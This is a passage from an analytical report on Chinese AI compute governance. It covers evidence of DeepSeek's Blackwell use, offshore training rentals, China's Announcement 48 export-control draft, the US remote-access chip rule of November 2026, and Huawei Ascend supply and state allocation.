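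Outside checks were thin in the first days after publication. DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed his results, but he didn't name them. By 14 November no outside group had fully repeated the hardware tests, and the public data left out the larger model, V4-Pro, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. Even so, DeepSeek very likely had access to at least one Blackwell system when it began V4-Flash, and it likely trained the model on such chips. The evidence for V4-Pro is weaker.

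His estimate of the number of chips is weaker still. From the model's size and training data, he calculated that V4-Flash would need 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells for six to eight weeks, with a plausible range of 250 to 4,500. The central figure is consistent with the roughly 2,000 chips that The Information reported, but the range is wide enough to fit many other numbers.

DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips is consistent with this. It released V4 with support for Huawei's Ascend line, and Reuters reported that some of the training ran on Ascend chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that 16,000 Ascend chips could serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of the fine-tuning after the main training run, but they conclude that this doesn't establish that the main run used Huawei chips.

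### How Beijing has treated the company

Chinese officials have taken a strong interest in DeepSeek since it released R1. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of the release, and Xi Jinping's televised meeting with business leaders in February 2025. The Information reported the next month that some employees could no longer travel abroad freely, that the company was holding their passports, and that provincial officials were screening investors who wanted to meet its managers. These measures suggest that the authorities considered the staff's knowledge sensitive, but they don't show that anyone had asked about chips.

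The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips. The attempt failed despite help from Huawei engineers, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's for inference. Officials who followed that effort would have learned that DeepSeek still needed Nvidia chips, though not necessarily how many it had. DeepSeek has since turned to Ascend again for its next model, V5.

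The talks over the H200 probably gave Beijing better information. DeepSeek would have had to justify its request for permission to buy some, so at least one central agency has probably seen the company's own account of its needs. DeepSeek also registered with MOFCOM in October 2026. It is unclear whether officials have ever inspected its server halls or asked for a full list of its chips, and an inspection could easily have stayed private.

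Beijing has publicly avoided the question of whether DeepSeek had Blackwells. After the American allegation of February 2026, the Chinese embassy in Washington neither confirmed nor denied the claim, but said that it opposed "drawing ideological lines" and the expansive use of export controls.

### What officials could know

The table compares the reported chips with the records officials would normally hold. The last two columns are inferences from the systems described in earlier sections.

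| Chips | Reported number | Likely official record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100s | 10,000, bought by High-Flyer in 2021 | Customs declarations | Transfers between the fund and DeepSeek |
| H800s and H20s | About 40,000, including orders | Customs declarations | The final user, if a distributor imported them |
| H100s | About 10,000 | Customs declarations, if truthful | The same, and any false description |
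| Huawei accelerators | About 16,000 | Allocation records | Which jobs they run |
| H200s | A limited number approved | NDRC approval | Chips that DeepSeek rents from others |
| Blackwells in China | 2,000 to 2,300 | Energy and project files | Chip model and supplier |
| Blackwells abroad | Unknown | None by default | Everything |

The Blackwells in Inner Mongolia, if they exist, would be hard to spot from electricity records. An eight-chip B200 server is rated at about 14.3 kilowatts, so 2,000 chips would draw roughly 4 megawatts with cooling. Under the region's rules, a separate project of that size needs only a county review. The chips would stand out even less in a larger building. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips alone would draw about 23 megawatts.

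If Beijing knew about DeepSeek's chip plans, it probably learned of them from people rather than files. State-backed institutions joined the funding round in which DeepSeek's representatives reportedly recommended Litong as a source of Blackwells. If those institutions heard the recommendation, people on a state payroll knew how DeepSeek expected to get banned chips. But Asianet Newsable's summary of The Information's account doesn't identify the investors who heard it.

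Officials at the CAC and MIIT have also been able to read foreign accusations since December 2025 that DeepSeek used Blackwells, and since November 2026 a technician with a few rented chips could repeat DePue's test on the published files. That test may not work for long. DePue found no such pattern in the later V4.1-Flash, and a developer who knows about the method can avoid detection by generating the starting values on different hardware.

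It is therefore reasonable to infer that central officials know DeepSeek trains on Nvidia chips, roughly how many Huawei chips it has, and that it faces credible accusations over Blackwells. The evidence does not show that Beijing approved the purchases or has counted the chips. Their location is also uncertain. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* points out that the chips behind the fingerprints could have been in an offshore data centre. In that case, Chinese customs, energy reviewers and grid companies would have no record of them.

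## Training abroad and the reach of Chinese law

A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia leaves no import declaration, energy review or electricity bill in China. Only data has to cross the border, with text and code going out and a finished model coming back. The Chinese state still has some legal authority over the company, its money and its technology, and it began to extend that authority in October 2026. A month later the US government moved to restrict the rentals.

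### Why developers train abroad and serve at home

Training abroad grew out of a gap in American rules. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not say whether that covered a foreign data centre that kept the chips and sold computing time to a Chinese customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had also advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, and a Chinese company could use Blackwell chips there without smuggling them.

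Training a model needs the best available chips in one place for a few months, while serving it to chatbot users means answering a stream of small requests, which weaker or Chinese-made chips can handle. Answering Chinese users from abroad would send their conversations out of the country, making them subject to China's data-export rules. The finished model is easy to move, since a one-gigabit-per-second line can carry a two-trillion-parameter model in about nine hours.

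Training data can be much bulkier. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of 80 terabytes, to train a model on rented Nvidia servers. Together they carried 4,800 terabytes.

The best-known cases involve large companies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the New York Times later reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. When an intermediary like Speedmatrix runs the chips, the building's owner may have no contract with Alibaba.

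A White House official has accused Moonshot of using a cluster in Thailand. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects to release major models half as often if it loses its overseas compute. Their account supports the claim that Moonshot depends on foreign chips, but not the accusation about Thailand.

### How much compute is abroad

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Any such estimate depends on how many chips are in third countries and what share of them Chinese customers rent, and the share is much harder to find.

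If the quarter is a share of a total that includes the rented chips, and the official June figure of about 2.2 million H100-equivalents covers the chips inside China, then about 730,000 H100-equivalents are abroad. That is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and enough for 22 frontier clusters. The figure is plausible, because it equals about 290,000 B200s in speed, roughly twice the number of chips that Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025.

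If rented chips abroad made up a third of the total by the end of 2027, there would be one for every two chips in China, or 1.1 million even if the domestic stock stopped growing. A share that large now looks unlikely because the American rule of November 2026 reduces the supply.

### What a foreign rental shows Beijing

Chinese law gives the state four ways to learn about a company's dealings abroad. None was designed to count chips.

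Under NDRC measures in force since March 2018, a company that uses money or other assets to acquire ownership or control of something abroad must file the project, or obtain approval if the country or industry is sensitive. The filing lists the investor, the destination, the amount and the content of the project. MOFCOM keeps a parallel record. Private companies file with the NDRC itself for investments of $300 million or more, and with their province for smaller ones. At about $264,000 per eight-chip server, $300 million would buy about 9,100 H100s, excluding the cost of the building. Renting computing time gives the customer no ownership or control, so it needs no filing.

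Payments are easier to trace. Rent for chips abroad counts as a payment for services, which China allows without prior approval, but the bank can ask for the contract and invoice. For payments above $50,000, the company normally also has to file a record with the tax authority. The latest quotation in The Business Times put the rent for a B300 at $7.19 an hour. A frontier run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 28 million hours on such chips, assuming 40% utilisation and 2.5 times the speed of an H100, and would cost about $200 million. Officials would find it hard to overlook a payment of that size from a mainland account, but they would be looking for tax evasion and capital flight.

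China's data-export rules cover the data a company sends abroad, wherever it does its computing. Under CAC provisions of March 2024, a company needs a security assessment to export "important data", a legal category for data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. It also needs one to export personal data on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal data on more than 10,000. The application identifies the foreign recipient and the purpose of the transfer. A developer that trains on public web text can avoid the procedure, and one that collects the text abroad has no text to send out of China.

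China also requires companies to get a licence to export any technology on its official restricted list and to register contracts for other technology exports, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Renting a server is buying a service, so these rules apply only if the customer's own technology goes abroad with the job.

| Hold | What officials learn | Does a plain rental trigger it? |
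|---|---|---|
| Outbound investment | Investor, country, amount, type of project | No |
| Foreign exchange | Payer, recipient, amount, contract if the bank asks | Yes, if the money leaves the mainland |
| Data export | Type and volume of data, recipient, purpose | Only if the company sends covered data |
| Technology export | Technology, recipient, country, intended use | Only if controlled technology leaves China |

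A developer with foreign income can avoid the only check that renting chips abroad triggers by itself. If a Singapore subsidiary signs the lease and pays with money it earned abroad, no currency leaves China and no mainland bank sees the invoice. Officials would then have to ask the company about the lease, as they did about plans to buy Nvidia chips. ByteDance earns money in many countries, and Moonshot and other start-ups sell their models overseas.

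### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's lists of restricted and prohibited technology exports. The proposal, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), is usually called Announcement 48. It is the only known national rule in China that depends on how much compute a model took to train.

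Six of the 23 AI entries would be bans and 17 would require a licence. The bans include AI that writes malicious code for attacks on critical systems, and models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal category. A company would need a licence for models trained on "important data", unless that data made up at most 0.1% of the training material and the company met further conditions.

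The entry that matters most for compute covers the core technology of advanced models: the weights (the trained parameters), key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training and running the model efficiently. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that a model needs to meet only one of three tests.

| Test | Chinese models that met it by 20 October 2026 | Main difficulty |
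|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 FLOP of training | None; the largest took about 2 × 10^25 | Outsiders can only estimate it |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, among them Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0 | A developer can design a model just below it |
| Among the world's top ten in certain capabilities when exported | Unclear | The draft names no ranking |

The numbers in the table come from Epoch AI, as quoted by ChinaTalk (2026). They show why the ministry didn't rely on FLOP alone. One of the four large models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has by the usual naming convention 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion active at a time. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a ninth of the threshold. The law firm Han Kun has asked how officials would count parameters in such a model, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

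The third test could cover much smaller models, since ranking in the top ten for safety, training efficiency or worldwide use might be enough to qualify. Z.AI, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, says its GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. GLM-5.4 is well under the size threshold but might qualify on its ranking.

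Another entry covers the techniques a developer needs to train on clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators: linking the chips, recovering from faults, scheduling the traffic between them and combining different types. The number of cards is again a rough measure of computing power, since 10,000 B200s are as fast as about 25,000 H100s and could finish a frontier run in 117 days without exceeding the limit. The entry may apply to any software that can run clusters above the limit, even when it is used on a smaller one.

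The proposal does not cover technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. In answers to reporters reprinted by ITHome (2026), MOFCOM promises automatic licences for several other cases, including new open-source releases and computing centres abroad that Chinese companies build and run themselves. A company could export as soon as it had reported, so Beijing would receive a record of each such centre even though it did not intend to refuse the licence.

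### Registration before the rule is final

The proposal isn't yet law, but until the final list appears, exporters of any of the 40 technologies must already register on a MOFCOM platform first, including for exports under way. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses technology in China for use abroad, or passes into foreign control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. MOFCOM requires the names of the exporter and recipient, the country, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value. Its summary of the fields doesn't include chips, the location of a data centre, or the size of a training run.

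MOFCOM said it wanted to understand the demand for such exports. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that came with interim registration, and thinks MOFCOM is trying to use this one to collect data before deciding what to license.

The quality of these data depends on the companies, because exporters must judge for themselves whether they are covered, according to ITHome's text of the answers. The form does include a question about exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk suggests this may refer to open-source releases and code shared within a corporate group. The latter would include training code that a Chinese parent sends to its Singapore subsidiary.

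### Does the rule cover training on rented servers?

MOFCOM's general test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Its examples mostly concern finished models:

| Arrangement | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use a model through an app, a website or an API (a connection between programs) | Not covered |
| A lightweight version runs on the customer's device | Not covered |
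| The developer runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Covered, with an automatic licence |
| A foreign customer receives the weights and runs the model | Covered; licence required |
| The developer trains on foreign-owned servers abroad | Not settled |

The last row is the common case for Chinese developers, and the answer probably depends on what they send abroad. If a company continues training abroad from a checkpoint made in China that already meets one of the three tests, restricted technology clearly leaves the country. Jincheng Tongda & Neal concludes that moving a listed model to servers abroad can count as an export even if the same company still operates it.

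A new model is harder to classify. Its weights are created abroad during training, so they never leave China. The design might be covered earlier, since an architecture with three trillion parameters exceeds the size test before anyone trains it. The FLOP test can't apply that early, because nobody has done the 10^26 operations when the code is sent abroad. A company could train past that threshold abroad, bring the model back and serve it in China without exporting anything that met the FLOP test when it left the country.

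Even if such training is covered, it may not qualify for an automatic licence. The ministry's list mentions joint research using foreign resources and centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves, but an ordinary lease of someone else's servers is neither. A person briefed on the matter told Reuters that researchers at major laboratories are asking whether they can train or run their most advanced models on foreign-owned servers abroad.

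The registration duty already in force is no clearer. A mainland company that rents servers in its own name and keeps its code to itself hasn't transferred or licensed its technology or been sold, so on a literal reading it has nothing to register. If its foreign subsidiary runs the job, the parent has arguably licensed technology for use abroad. Whether the same rental reaches MOFCOM's database may therefore depend on which company in the group signed the lease.

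Comments closed on 15 November. A source familiar with the discussions had told Reuters that Beijing expected to adopt the proposals by the end of the year and issue guidelines afterwards. As of early December 2026, no final list is known to have appeared. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the controls as a proposal, but it also describes the consultation as open, so it may have been written earlier. Registration continues, and developers have an incentive to publish large models before the licence requirement starts.

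Whatever its final wording, the rule would give Beijing at most a partial view of frontier training. A company that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in China and sold access through an API would have no reason to contact MOFCOM. If officials decide that the code alone isn't covered, a company that trained such a model from scratch abroad and brought it back to China would have no reason to do so either.

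### The American rule of November 2026

BIS's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, four days after comments on the Chinese proposal closed. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced American chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance.

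That is a low limit, equal to about 750 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to the US broadcaster VOA. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take over ten years to complete a frontier training run and about two years to complete the largest run any Chinese developer is estimated to have done.

According to National Law Review, splitting a job between sites does not avoid the limit, because the rule adds together "linked" data centres that share computing resources or workloads. The rule also covers access through intermediaries. Chips installed before November can become subject to it if the data centre's operator starts renting them to Chinese customers above the limit. Exporters must check who owns the data centre's customers, which gives Washington a new source of information.

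Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk future export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA, so the period ends on 17 February 2027. Shipments already on their way could proceed if they arrived within 30 days. If providers can go on serving their Chinese customers while they wait for a licence, as the terms imply, a developer with a sufficiently large cluster would have just enough time to finish a 90-day training run that began on the day the rule took effect.

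The rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick videos for users, could matter a great deal to ByteDance. Recommenders and language models can run on the same accelerators, and a provider of bare-metal servers would find it hard to tell which a customer was running.

The legal basis for the rule is contested. BIS now says that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, but many providers had understood it to be legal. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed new legislation. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. Providers who rented chips to Chinese developers in good faith now have a reason to keep quiet about it, so records of past training abroad may become harder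 for everyone to obtain, including Beijing.

China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised "necessary measures". The Chinese government seems unlikely to help enforce the rule by pressing companies to declare their foreign rentals publicly.

### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The Business Times carried the Reuters report on both companies a week after the rule took effect. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November but did not. One source said the delay was partly due to American companies' better safeguards against distillation. Z.AI had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source said the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

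Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. It has not reported a delay. Moonshot depends on foreign chips, so it might be exaggerating the forecast to win sympathy from the Beijing officials who approve H200 purchases.

The two accounts do show where some of the training takes place. A rule about foreign data centres could delay GLM-5.5 only if Z.AI planned to do much of the training abroad. At three trillion parameters, the model would also exceed the size threshold in Announcement 48. The training run could therefore need permission from Washington for the chips and from Beijing for the technology.

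### Back to China, or further out of sight?

If the American rule works and Chinese developers lose most of the 730,000 H100-equivalents implied by the Institute for Progress estimate, Beijing could replace much of that compute by letting in the roughly 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. Training would then move into China from places where Beijing has almost no records. Each chip would arrive with an NDRC approval and a customs declaration, and the clusters would need energy reviews and grid connections. The move would also suit China's leadership, which prefers to keep research in China and sell access abroad, according to Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura.

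But it would require Beijing to relax its own limits on Nvidia chips, which it may not do. Nvidia has also stopped shipping H200s to China, so the stock in Hong Kong may not be replenished. If developers can't get enough chips at home, some will look for ways to keep renting.

A Chinese developer could ask its provider to apply for an American licence, which would inform Washington about the cluster but not Beijing. The developer could also build its own centre abroad with Chinese chips, which the American rule doesn't cover unless they contain American technology. Beijing would learn the most about foreign compute from this second option, because the company would have to file the investment and apply for an automatic licence.

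The developer could also hide its role by renting through a company that appears to have no Chinese owner, with foreign directors and foreign money. The aim would be to deceive American investigators, but this would also keep the rental out of Chinese records, because no investment file would name the developer and no mainland bank would handle the payment. Registering with MOFCOM would put in writing a connection the company was denying elsewhere. Officials in Beijing might still hear of the rental from the founders, but they would have to know to ask.

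Early signs from the rental market suggest a real loss of Chinese customers. The Business Times reported that the price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19, and that data centres in Asia have begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese demand. If developers had switched to shell companies, the chips would have stayed busy and their price would probably have held. A 7% fall over a few weeks could have other causes, though, and most providers are still within the 90-day transition.

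The outcome is likely to depend on the size of the job. A frontier run in 90 days needs about 43 times the compute the American rule allows, in one place or on linked sites, and a foreign provider would take a serious risk by accepting a customer it couldn't identify. Runs of that size are the most likely to return to China or stop. The largest runs Chinese developers have done so far would need only about 2,600 Blackwell chips for 90 days, and experiments and distillation need fewer. These smaller jobs are easier to place through a shell company, so Beijing may see more of the biggest training runs and less of everything else.

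Malaysia's government may end up with some of the missing records. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their accelerator imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If Malaysia enforces this, its officials will know more than the NDRC does about the chips that Chinese developers rent in Johor.

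## Huawei Ascend supply and state allocation

If the American rule on remote access holds, Chinese developers will have to do more of their training on chips designed and made in China. Beijing can count these chips most easily because they come from a few designers, and officials already have a say in how much each designer can produce. Smuggled H100s are harder to track because they may have passed through any of dozens of traders.

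### Few sellers and few factories

The research firm Bernstein estimates that China's AI chip market was worth about $20.4 billion in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. Huawei and Nvidia each had roughly 40% of it. Hygon and Cambricon had 4% each, and the chip units of Alibaba (T-Head) and Baidu (Kunlunxin) had 3% each. Other Chinese makers together had less than 4%. Huawei and the four smaller Chinese companies named here therefore made more than nine-tenths of all sales by Chinese makers.

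These companies depend on even fewer factories. A chip factory, or foundry, prints dozens of processors, called dies, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. China's main foundry for advanced chips is the state-backed Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, count 15 designers competing for its most advanced lines. Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. HBM is scarce in China.

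Each step in production should leave a record. The table is inferred from how the industry works, and no known rule requires the companies to send all these records to one ministry.

| Step | Who holds the record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Foundry | Wafers made for each designer | How many dies work |
| Memory | Memory maker | Stacks delivered | Which chips they go into |
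| Assembly and testing | Packaging company | Working chips, probably by serial number | The buyer |
| Sale | Designer | Buyer, model, quantity | Later transfers |
| Installation | Designer's engineers and the operator | Address and size of the cluster | Which model it trains |

Officials can check these records against each other, which they can't do for smuggled chips. The wafers set one ceiling on the number of accelerators, and the memory sets another:

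accelerators ≤ wafers × dies per wafer × share that work ÷ dies per accelerator

Huawei's production forecasts for 2025 and 2026 counted dies it already had in stock and allowed for the number it expected to fail, according to a press report reprinted by IEEE ComSoc, a society of communications engineers. Sales in one year can therefore exceed the number of chips that year's wafers could yield.

Production is also spreading to other sites. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a Nikkei Asia report, says that two Huawei-linked companies in southern China, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, are preparing to make chips. It adds that Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has joined the effort. TrendForce reported in 2025 that three plants serving Huawei could together overtake SMIC's comparable lines. The city of Dongguan supports Guangmao, so some city officials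 know about its plant, but officials in Beijing may not.

Some chips are never sold. Alibaba, for example, can put T-Head processors straight into its own cloud, and the only outside records would be those of the foundry and the packaging company.

### How many Ascend chips Huawei makes

Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to people cited by the Wall Street Journal, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. About 750,000 would be from the new Ascend 950 series. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* instead gives 750,000 as the target for one model, the 950PR. These figures are plans described by unnamed people, and Huawei may not meet them.

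The Ascend 950 series is slower than an H100. Huawei rates a system of 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips, the training version, at 8 EFLOPS on 8-bit numbers. That is about 10^15 operations per second per chip, half the speed of an H100. The 950PR, built mainly for inference, has about 0.45 of an H100's speed, based on the 4-bit figure in *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026). The older 910C has about 0.8 of an H100's speed, and the 910B about 0.4. Nobody has published the split between the older models, so the table shows the two extremes.

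| Planned for 2026 | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 series | 750,000 | 340,000–375,000 |
| Older models, if all are 910Bs | 750,000 | 300,000 |
| Older models, if all are 910Cs | 750,000 | 600,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | 640,000–975,000 |

On paper, the total is enough to fill 20 to 30 frontier clusters. Fewer would be suitable for training, because the 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, less than half that of an H100, and the 950DT was not due until the last quarter of 2026.

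Huawei has published one figure itself. Its rotating chairman, Wang Tao, said in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of 910C chips, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. A super-node links many chips so closely that they work almost as one machine. If each has the standard 384 chips, the total is about 384,000 chips, or some 300,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei presumably knows where all of these chips are.

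### Wafers or memory

Estimates of China's monthly capacity for advanced wafers differ by more than a factor of two. Nikkei's sources put it below 20,000 in early 2026, and the Wall Street Journal's put it at about 30,000 in 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives 45,000 for SMIC by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls that conservative. Different definitions of "advanced" probably explain some of the gap. SMIC avoids describing any of its plants as advanced, according to KrASIA.

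By a rough calculation, Huawei's plan could fit within even the lowest capacity estimate. If each of the 1.5 million accelerators needs two dies of 650 square millimetres, about 80 dies fit on a wafer. At a yield of 40%, meaning that 40% of the dies work, Huawei would need about 7,800 wafers a month. At 20%, it would need about 15,600. But SMIC uses the same lines for Huawei's phone processors and other designers' chips, so poor yields could easily cause a shortage.

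Memory looks like the tighter limit on chips for training. Washington bars the three main producers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, from selling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, and no Chinese company yet makes it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. Huawei designs its own HBM but doesn't say who manufactures it. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend by the end of 2025, and a July 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence survey also describes the bottleneck shifting towards memory, according to Gao (2026), *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*.

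DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, disagrees. He told investors that advanced manufacturing capacity would be the main constraint on Chinese chips from 2026 to 2028 and should ease within about five years. As a buyer of the chips, he sees the shortage but may not know its cause. Huawei acknowledged in September that its capacity falls short of domestic demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*.

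If memory limits production, HBM deliveries are a good way to estimate how many chips Huawei can make. At 128 gigabytes each, 750,000 chips in the 950 series need at least 96 million gigabytes of HBM. An official who knew how much the unnamed manufacturer had delivered could calculate the maximum number of chips without asking Huawei.

### Huawei's roadmap and the other designers

In September 2026 Huawei announced plans to release a new generation of chips every year until 2029. The table combines the specifications in Tom's Hardware and DonanımHaber's *Huawei’nin hedefinde Nvidia’nın çip imparatorluğu var* with those of the 950DT. Speeds are for calculations with 8-bit numbers.

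| Chip | Due | Speed (PFLOPS) | Memory | Memory speed | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | On sale since 2022 | 2 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | 1 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 0.5 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 1 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | 1 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s | 3.6 |

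An Ascend 970 should follow in 2028. Huawei moved the 960DT's release up by three quarters, but it will still arrive more than four years after Nvidia's H100, whose arithmetic speed it matches. Nvidia's next processor, the VR200, is rated at 35 PFLOPS for training on 4-bit numbers, nearly nine times the 960DT's 4 PFLOPS. Officials' chip counts will go out of date quickly under this roadmap, because a frontier training run that needs 65,000 950DTs would need half as many 960DTs a few months later.

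Alibaba is the most ambitious of the other designers. In September its chief executive called the new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Cambricon supplies Alibaba Cloud with inference chips and is developing new ones with Alibaba. Hygon's AI chips brought in 2.74 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, up 45% from a year earlier. Tencent, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren also design accelerators, but their sales are much smaller.

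### Who decides which customers get chips

State control is best documented at the foundry. *America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the government had begun to intervene in the distribution of SMIC's output and was trying to put Huawei first. Three months later, two people told Nikkei that central and local governments were deciding how much capacity each designer got. Huawei had the most support, followed by Cambricon, T-Head, Sugon, and others such as Moore Threads and MetaX. Both newspapers, using their own sources, describe government intervention in allocation, so that much is probably right. Neither names the ministry in charge or describes a written quota.

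There is much less evidence that the state chooses who may buy finished chips. Tom's Hardware's *China officials overseeing allocation of high-end AI chips, prioritizing homegrown options*, a summary of the Journal's reporting, describes officials overseeing the allocation of the chips themselves. The Journal describes intervention in SMIC's production, so the summary may overstate what it reported. When Liang said that DeepSeek had been "allocated" about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, he could have meant a government decision or Huawei's own division of its supply among customers.

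Huawei's behaviour looks largely commercial. Its forecast of $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, up from $7.5 billion, is based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, all private companies. The price of the 950PR rose by about 20% as demand grew, which suggests that Huawei rations its chips partly by price. It has also kept some of its chips. According to the Journal's article in Hindustan Times, it has installed many of its latest ones in one large facility in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia. If Huawei rents them out, it has records of customer names and chip-hours as well as sales.

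State-backed clusters order Ascend chips from Huawei because the rule against foreign chips in state-funded data centres leaves them few alternatives. However, no report describes an instruction for Huawei to serve them before private customers.

Officials have put more visible pressure on buyers. According to people cited by the Journal, Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang warned large AI companies that anyone who refused to use domestic chips was a traitor. In May 2026, according to The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров*, nine types of Chinese AI chip, including ones from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads, passed a security review that lets suppliers sell them to sectors with strict data protection.

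Buyers have responded only partly. In the Bloomberg Intelligence survey, 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies expected to spend 46% of their accelerator budgets on domestic products over the next year, up from 30%. The survey didn't focus on leading AI developers, which have more reason than banks or retailers to want Nvidia's chips.

### The 2-trillion-yuan plan

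The largest planned purchase of Chinese accelerators comes from the state. According to The Insider's summary, Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. At least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, would come from domestic suppliers, above all Huawei. The state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites, and the government would link them into one network by 2028. Sovereign debt and state funds would cover most of the cost, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. The total excludes spending by companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

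Bloomberg's sources said the plan was at an early stage and its details could change. A month later, Gao's Bloomberg article stated that China "is allocating" roughly 2 trillion yuan, but it relied on the earlier report, so the firmer wording is not evidence that Beijing has approved the money.

The plan would need far more chips than Huawei now sells. If half the money went to accelerators and 80% of that to Chinese ones, the state would buy about $24 billion of Chinese accelerators a year, twice Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026. James (2026) also doubts that local production can meet the 2028 timetable (*China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*).

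If Beijing builds the network, it will know more about those chips than about any others in the country, because a ministry could ask two state-owned operators where each chip is and what each customer is billed. The most capable private developers might still train elsewhere, though the plan could make that harder by absorbing chips they would otherwise have bought.

### DeepSeek's V5

Good records of Chinese chips help Beijing track frontier training only if developers can train frontier models on those chips. DeepSeek's next model, V5, is the clearest test so far of whether they can.

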